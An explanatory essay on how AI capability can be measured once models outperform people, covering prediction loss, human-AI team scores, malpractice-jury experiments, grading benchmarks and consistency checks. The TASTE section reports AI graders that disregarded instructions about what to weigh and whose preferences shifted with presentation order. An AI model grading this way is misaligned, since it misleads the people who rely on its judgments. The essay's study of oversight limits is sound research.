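In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by how well they predict text they haven't seen, a measure that involves no tasks, and use the results to inform shared safety standards.

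A language model starts out by learning to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score the predictions. For every token in a text, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

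loss = −average of ln(probability of the actual next token)

If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50 percent and 20 percent, its loss over the two would be (0.69 + 1.61) ÷ 2 = 1.15. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity, where lower is better, and measured it on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each one into the typical probability the model gave the right token.

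| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to write an answer key or take the test for comparison. The loss can keep falling until only the truly unpredictable part of the text is left. Nobody knows how large that part is, so we can't tell from a loss of 0.70 how much further it can fall.

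Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

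Seven times faster in loss doesn't mean seven times faster in ability, which is Lewis's point about units. How loss relates to ability is also known only afterward. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can report that a model at 0.76 did important mathematics, but nobody could have predicted that from the number alone.

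Mowshowitz supports publishing the measure but thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters, because it covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, so anyone who relied on loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI's models had hardly improved. Yet in those years models learned to solve problems by reasoning at length, an ability that OpenAI says doesn't reduce the loss.

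Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently and the loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 250. One divides the file into 250 tokens and scores 1.0, while the other divides it into 200 and scores 1.25. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's series may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

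The text OpenAI uses for its test is also private code. Competitors can't run the same test unless OpenAI shares the code, and then they could train on it. A shared safety standard would probably need an outside body to hold the test text and run every company's models on it.

### Evaluating people and AI together

All of these tests score the machine by itself, although many people will use it as an assistant. Scoring the person and the machine as a team can reverse the ranking. Suppose that one medical system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a doctor would easily spot eight of its 10 mistakes. Another gets 94 right, but its six mistakes are so plausible that the doctor would miss them all. If the doctor corrects every mistake she spots and never overrules a correct answer, the team gets 98 cases right with the first system and 94 with the second. A benchmark that scores only the machine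 would rank the worse partner higher, and a developer who trained for that benchmark would have little reason to make mistakes easier to notice.

A full comparison has three groups: people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Suppose they score as follows on 100 tasks, first with an older model and then with a newer one.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 50 | 70 |
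| Newer model | 60 | 90 | 88 |

Help from the older model raises people's scores by 10 points, and help from the newer one raises them by 28. This gain matters to someone assessing whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous chemical. A hospital deciding whether doctors should still review every scan needs to know instead how much adding a person improves on the AI alone. Adding a person raised the score by 20 points with the older model but lowers it by 2 with the newer one, because people now overrule the AI more often than they should.

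In medicine, doctors still added something to the AI systems in the 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, but such evidence will date quickly.

A team score also depends on which people take part, how much they have practiced with the system, and how the system presents its answers. Once most professionals use AI every day, researchers may struggle to find anyone who normally works without it, so the "people alone" group could stop reflecting how people actually work. If the machine gets so far ahead that people can only accept its answers, the team will score the same as the machine alone. The comparison would then show that people no longer contribute, but not how far ahead the machine is. Scoring a team also always requires a way to tell whether its answer is right.

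### Work that none of the anchors reaches

| Replacement anchor | What it reports | How far above people it can measure | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Length of task the model completes half the time | Up to the longest task that people can finish | Few timed long tasks, and little messy work |
| Elo rating | Chance of beating another system | Until every game is a draw | Work that isn't a contest |
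| Capabilities index | Position on a scale shared with other models and tests | Up to the hardest unsaturated test | Units have no fixed meaning |
| Human tiers or population share | Which people, or how many, do as well | Up to the best person | Very few human scores near the top |
| Checked outcome | Success or failure, often with a cost | No limit | Goals that nobody can state exactly |
| Prediction loss | How well the model predicts unseen text | Until only unpredictable text is left | Misses later training, and abilities are hard to foresee |
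| Person working with AI | Results with and without the machine or the person | As far as the measure of results allows | Depends on the people, and needs a way to score them |

These anchors work best for programming, mathematics and games, where results are quick to check. Companies also find it easiest to train models on such work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress elsewhere might not have sped up in the same way. Progress elsewhere may also have sped up without anyone having a test that would detect it.

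METR's November update included some work of the other kind. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In both cases the models were still below the human level, so people could recognize the poor work. If a model proposed an evaluation too good for METR's staff to appreciate, they might reject it too, and none of the anchors in the table would reveal the mistake.

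Later outcomes can show whether a system was right only if they become known and someone records them. Manheim imagines a system that detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. The test counts this as a false alarm, so the better system gets the lower score. A hospital could find the mistake by checking a year later which of the patients the system flagged had cancer, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would do so.

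Treatment is harder to check than diagnosis. If the system recommends a drug that every doctor considers wrong for the patient, the doctors will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked. A randomized trial could settle the question for one drug and one disease, but only if an ethics committee approved a treatment its own experts thought harmful. Decisions that happen only once, such as whether a country should sign a treaty, cannot be tested this way. It may take ten years to learn whether a choice of research direction was right, and by then the model that made it will be long out of use.

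## Whether jurors, experts and graders can still make the comparison

An assessor has to imagine the reference human, understand the act being judged, and tell a better performance from a worse one. Researchers have tested each of these abilities, mostly with short written scenarios. People had trouble with all three long before AI outperformed them, so it is important to distinguish those older difficulties from new ones.

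### What jurors imagine

Jaeger (2021) ran four experiments on how laypeople decide whether conduct is reasonable. Their judgments consistently depended on how other people behave and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. In one comparison, participants rated skipping a precaution that 90 percent of people take about five points more negligent, on a 21-point scale, than skipping one that 10 percent take. Whether the precaution was cheap changed the ratings by only about one point, which could have been chance.

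Jurors who think this way don't apply the Hand formula. They would find it hard to conclude that a whole trade had been too slow to adopt new equipment, as Learned Hand did about tugboats. In a malpractice case they would in effect apply the old custom rule, even in states that have dropped it.

Other experiments suggest that people often base the imagined person on themselves or the defendant. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, cites a 2020 study in which people judging a harmful act relied more on what they would have done themselves than on the reasonably prudent person. In *How to make a reasonable person*, participants started from the defendant, kept the defendant's normal attributes, and mentally undid the harm by focusing on relevant, abnormal actions. A juror who did this for a doctor with an AI system would probably imagine a reasonable doctor who also had one.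 If nearly all doctors used AI, the juror might treat overruling it as the abnormal action to undo.

### Accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how potential jurors judge a doctor who gets advice from AI. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, representative of the country by age, race and sex. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system, which had regulatory approval, recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision.

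In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The table sorts the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave and whether the AI had recommended it. The last two columns give the average effect of each factor.

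| Sample | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed | Gain if AI agreed | Gain if dose was standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| US laypeople, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

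In a 2020 study, participants rated how reasonable doctors' treatment decisions were, and agreeing with the AI improved a doctor's rating almost twice as much as giving the standard dose did. Legal scholars had warned that doctors would avoid unorthodox AI advice for fear of being sued, but the participants rated accepting such advice at least as reasonable as rejecting it.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. In a second experiment three years later, American laypeople gave the AI's agreement only about a third as much weight as in the first. The two experiments used slightly different wording for the question, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but the results showed no sign of an increase.

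Neither experiment shows how jurors would treat a machine that is better than doctors, because participants learned nothing about the system's accuracy. Hindsight bias may also explain part of the effect, and real jurors would share it. When the doctor rejected the AI's advice and the patient came to harm, the story implied that the AI had been right.

The exclusions are some evidence about the second ability, understanding the act. Of the 2,060 people who finished the first experiment, 693 failed questions that checked whether they had followed a short story about one drug and two doses. People filling in an online survey pay less attention than jurors, and the results held when the researchers included everyone who had been excluded. But jurors in a real trial would also have to follow two experts who disagreed about how the AI worked.

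### Missing what the AI found

Cases in which a radiologist misses something an AI system found test more directly whether laypeople judge doctors against machines. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran with more than 1,300 participants and published in *NEJM AI*. Each participant read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

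| What participants learned about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Among participants given no further information, 17 more in every 100 blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed when the AI had found it than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, only slightly fewer blamed the radiologist than when there was no AI, and the difference could have been chance.

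In the brain bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false removed all of the extra blame. This was sensible, because such an alarm gives a radiologist little reason to abandon a confident reading. Participants were also more lenient when told that the AI, which had missed the bleed too, rarely misses anything. That was also sensible, because a bleed missed by such a system was probably hard to see. Disclosing the error rates in the cancer case moved blame in the same direction, but the changes were small enough to be chance.

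Jurors may not always hear the error rate that would help them most. As in Berz's mammogram example, a system that finds 95 percent of bleeds can still be wrong in half of its alarms, because most scans show no bleed. The patient's lawyer could truthfully quote the 95 percent, and the radiologist's lawyer could truthfully say that half the alarms are false. A jury that heard only one of these figures would get a distorted idea of how good the system was.

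In a follow-up experiment described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 adults read about a patient with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. In the first version, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) in the second.

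The AI outperformed the radiologist by the same amount in both versions, so participants can't have been simply comparing the two. Double reading lowered blame to about the level found in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for effort, or treated the flag as a warning that deserved a second look. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A later AJMC article raises another possibility, that people expect too much of AI and so judge doctors who contradict it harshly.

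A cleaner test would involve a radiologist who never had AI. The patient's lawyer would run an AI system on the old scan and tell the jury that it found the bleed in seconds. The radiologist would have had no warning to ignore, so any additional blame would come from the comparison itself. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports only the conclusion that laypeople blame a doctor more for disagreeing with a correct machine, but still care how the doctor worked.

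Hospitals may respond to such results by changing how radiologists read scans. Radiology Business's *Medical malpractice and AI* points out that hospitals would have to weigh the legal protection against efficiency, one of the main reasons to buy AI.

### What an unaided professional would have done

Jurors usually depend on expert witnesses to describe what a competent professional would do. If AI becomes routine, an expert may know well how a competent radiologist works with it but have only old memories of how one works without it. A court could still need evidence about unaided work. Suppose a hospital's AI system fails for a day in 2035 and a radiologist misses a small fracture, or the AI misses the fracture and the patient argues that a competent human should have caught it anyway. In both cases, the patient has to prove what a competent radiologist would have found without AI's help.

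An expert could test this by hiding the scan among 50 others and asking 20 radiologists to read them all without AI. If 12 found the fracture, the court would have better evidence than one witness's opinion. But if the 20 had not read scans without AI for years, the test would measure how well radiologists perform when out of practice.

Skill may fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four centers in Poland, before and after the centers started using AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The two groups contained different patients, not assigned at random, so something other than lost skill could explain part of the drop. Still, the detection rate fell by about a fifth within months, a decline of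 the kind Froomkin and colleagues predicted for radiology.

A decline in skill like this would also lower the legal standard. If the standard is what competent members of the profession do, and they now find adenomas in 22 percent of patients without AI, a doctor who finds them in 22 percent is competent. The same doctor would have looked weak a year earlier. An older expert who remembered the higher rate might hold the doctor to a level that few colleagues could still reach.

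For work that can wait, a court could avoid the problem by asking whether a careful doctor would have gone ahead without AI. Experts who use AI every day can answer that. The question doesn't help with an emergency or with an error the AI made.

Routine records would help more. Hospitals could have doctors diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's answer, to keep their skills in use. The records would also give courts dated evidence of what competent doctors find on their own.

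This evidence will soon matter in England. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the ethicist Daniel Sokol reported in September 2026 that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and to give a reason other than the fact that the AI made it.

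Experts may not resist an AI's influence any better than jurors do. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, and the 248 physicians in Tacconelli and colleagues' experiment stood in for such experts. They rated a colleague significantly better when the colleague had agreed with the AI, but whether the colleague had given the standard dose had no statistically significant effect. The physicians were volunteers from four university hospitals, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest preference for standard care. Still, the result gives little reason to think that professionals would defend their usual practice against a computer.

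### Graders who can no longer improve the answer

Graders of AI models have a related problem when a model's answers become as good as their own. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on 5,000 medical conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the scoring criteria. OpenAI also asked doctors to write answers, some without AI and others with model-written answers they could start from. On average, doctors improved on the answers of models from September 2024 but not on those of models from April 2025.

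This doesn't show that doctors had lost the ability to grade. Writing a long, complete reply to a stranger's message is not normal medical work, and the scoring rewards completeness. The doctors also supplied the criteria, so they could still say what a good answer should contain. But a model would earn no credit for a correct observation that no doctor had listed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that people were still ahead of AI models at a different task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researcher 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

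HealthBench and TASTE support different conclusions partly because they test different abilities. A model can write a better medical answer than a doctor and still be bad at choosing between research plans. Medicine also has a large body of settled knowledge that a list of criteria can capture, while nobody knows yet which safety proposals would have worked.

The scoring matters at least as much, because TASTE treats whatever the researchers preferred as the correct answer. The answer-key ceiling therefore applies again, with opinions in place of facts. TASTE can show that a model falls short of experts, but not that it has overtaken them.

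The 77 percent figure also comes from unusually clear cases. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent. Restricting the pairs to those with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale raised agreement further. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, an average of six minutes each, before an hour of discussion.

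The scoring scale also limits what graders can record. A 1 means that a proposal resembles the output of a typical language model, and a 5 means that it could have come from a full-time safety researcher. A proposal better than anything such a researcher would write would also get a 5, even if graders noticed that it was better.

### Contradictions as evidence

An assessor who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a method on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The assessor finds a rule that must hold between the true answers to related questions, then searches for cases in which the model's answers break it. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage, the assessor can tell before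 the tournament that at least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win without surviving the group stage.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win, as any beginner can confirm. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, rotated and reflected them, and compared the ratings. In 0.09 percent of cases, about 180 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.5. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many. Having the engine search eight times as many moves reduced the failures by a factor of only three to seven.

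A more general test swapped White and Black in 400,000 positions from a database of games. Leela was much more consistent here, with fewer than 0.01 percent of its ratings changing by more than 0.5. So how often a model fails depends heavily on which rule the assessor thinks to check.

These checks miss consistent errors. A chess engine would pass all of them if it rated every position a draw, or if it overvalued knights equally for both players. In medicine, a hospital could flip a mammogram from left to right and check that the AI still finds the tumor. An AI that overlooks a rare cancer would overlook it in both images and pass. If the doctors who labeled its training scans had all missed that cancer too, the hospital would find no contradiction.

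A failed check doesn't make a machine worse than a person either. Leela occasionally contradicts itself but still beats every grandmaster. The method works best for finding specific answers that nobody should rely on and for comparing versions of the same system.

Baig and colleagues in effect ran such a check on AI graders. When they showed a model the same two research proposals in the opposite order, its stated preference changed by up to 25 percentage points. The model's judgment is therefore unreliable, and we can tell this without knowing which proposal is better. Human graders can be tested the same way, ideally with enough time between the two readings for them to forget the first.

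### Help from a machine

A human grader can also use an AI assistant that points out possible mistakes. This helps because checking a suspected mistake is often much easier than finding it. A reviewer might read a 40-page proof without noticing that one step divides by zero, but could confirm it in a minute if the assistant pointed to the line.

The disagreements between the TASTE researchers suggest how far such help could go. Baig and colleagues analyzed recordings of the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 6 percent came from confusing text and 9 percent from ignorance of earlier work. An assistant could help with these three causes, which account for about a third of the disagreements, by quoting the misread passage or finding the earlier paper, and the researcher could verify either.

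Another 44 percent came from different expectations about what would work, or from different views on a project's importance, novelty and feasibility. An assistant could only argue for one side of these disagreements. If it argued well and the researcher gave in, the grade would be recorded as the researcher's but reflect the assistant's opinion.

The assistant may also have its own biases. The TASTE researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. Its overall score of 60 percent implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. A grader who relied on it would have been misled most often when comparing two answers to the same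 question.

As a precaution, graders can grade the work before they see the assistant's comments, then record what they changed afterward. An organizer can also plant known errors and count how many the graders catch with and without the assistant's help. If the help raises the catch rate from 8 in 20 to 17 in 20, it is probably worthwhile. This test doesn't measure how well graders catch errors too subtle for the organizer to have planted.

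For HealthBench, doctors wrote the scoring criteria in advance, and a language model checks each answer against them. This method is cheap and can cover thousands of answers, but it works only where people can write the criteria beforehand.

### Simulated jurors

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes using language models to estimate how ordinary people would judge reasonableness. Judges now rely mostly on intuition for this, since surveys are slow and expensive. A model might simply repeat legal textbooks, though, or guess what the questioner wants to hear. Arbel's method tries to prevent both:

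1. Give the model an invented identity, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education.
2. Show it one randomly chosen version of a scenario and ask for a judgment.
3. Start a new session for each judgment, so the model can't adjust its answer to match earlier ones.
4. Compare the average answers between versions, as in an experiment with people.

He repeated Jaeger's negligence experiment with seven models and 99 invented people, who each judged four scenarios. As with Jaeger's participants, whether a precaution was common affected the models' ratings more than whether it was cheap. But both effects were larger in the models. Making the precaution common raised negligence ratings by 9.7 points, compared with 5.0 in humans, and making it cheap raised them by 4.4 points, compared with 1.1.

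In a second experiment, a customer buys an item only to earn reward points, and the clerk lies about either what the item is or whether it earns points. People think the lie about points matters more to the customer, yet they think the customer consented more fully in that case, the opposite of what legal doctrine would suggest. Seven of eight models reproduced the human pattern on consent, and seven of eight reproduced it on importance, so their answers were probably not just restatements of the law. Overall, the models attributed much less consent to the customer than people did.

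A third experiment, about a hidden $2.99 fee, tested whether the models responded more like consumers or lawyers. Five of the eight were closer to consumers, which could easily be chance.

On this evidence, simulated jurors can suggest which facts will matter to real jurors, but not how much they will matter. A lawyer could use them to choose which arguments to test on people, but a judge who relied on the size of a simulated effect could be badly wrong. Arbel also warns that models are biased toward majority views and go out of date as social norms change. Going out of date is a serious problem for judgments about AI, because the weight American laypeople gave to a machine's agreement seems to have fallen by two thirds in three years.

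None of the three experiments involved a doctor or driver whom a machine had outperformed. The double-read study would be a good test of the models Arbel used. It appeared in March 2026, after their release, so they couldn't have memorized the result. If they predicted that reading the scan twice would reduce blame by about 22 points, there would be more reason to trust them on cases where a machine has outperformed a person.

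### Applying the human standard or replacing it

Arbel compares a simulated reasonable person to a dictionary, which a judge can consult and then decline to follow if she explains why. On that view, the AI doesn't replace the human standard, because judges use it only to learn what people think. But a dictionary stays accurate only if its editors keep reading what people write. If courts stopped asking real people and consulted a model trained in 2025, they would be applying the attitudes of 2025, along with the model's errors about them.

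Predicting jurors' decisions accurately can also conflict with applying the law accurately. The models gave the cost of a precaution four times as much weight as Jaeger's participants did. That makes them worse at predicting what jurors will decide, but it may make them better at applying the Hand formula, under which cost should matter. Before using an AI assessor, a court would have to decide whether it wants to know what jurors would say or what they ought to say. The reasonable person standard has always mixed the two, and a jury could combine them without explaining how.

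One practical way to test whether the standard is still human is to see what happens when people disagree with the AI. A court system could send a random one in 20 cases to a human panel that hasn't seen the AI's answer. If the court system corrects the AI whenever the panel consistently disagrees with it, the AI is applying a human standard, but if the court system treats the disagreements as human error, the AI has become the standard.

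Treating them as human error is right for some questions. Whether a scan shows a bleed doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and a panel of doctors who disagreed with a better system would usually be wrong. But whether a radiologist was careless to trust a confident reading over an alarm that is false half the time depends partly on what people may fairly expect of one another. Jurors could learn from a machine how visible the bleed was and how many radiologists find such bleeds without help, but they would still have to decide how much care the patient was owed.
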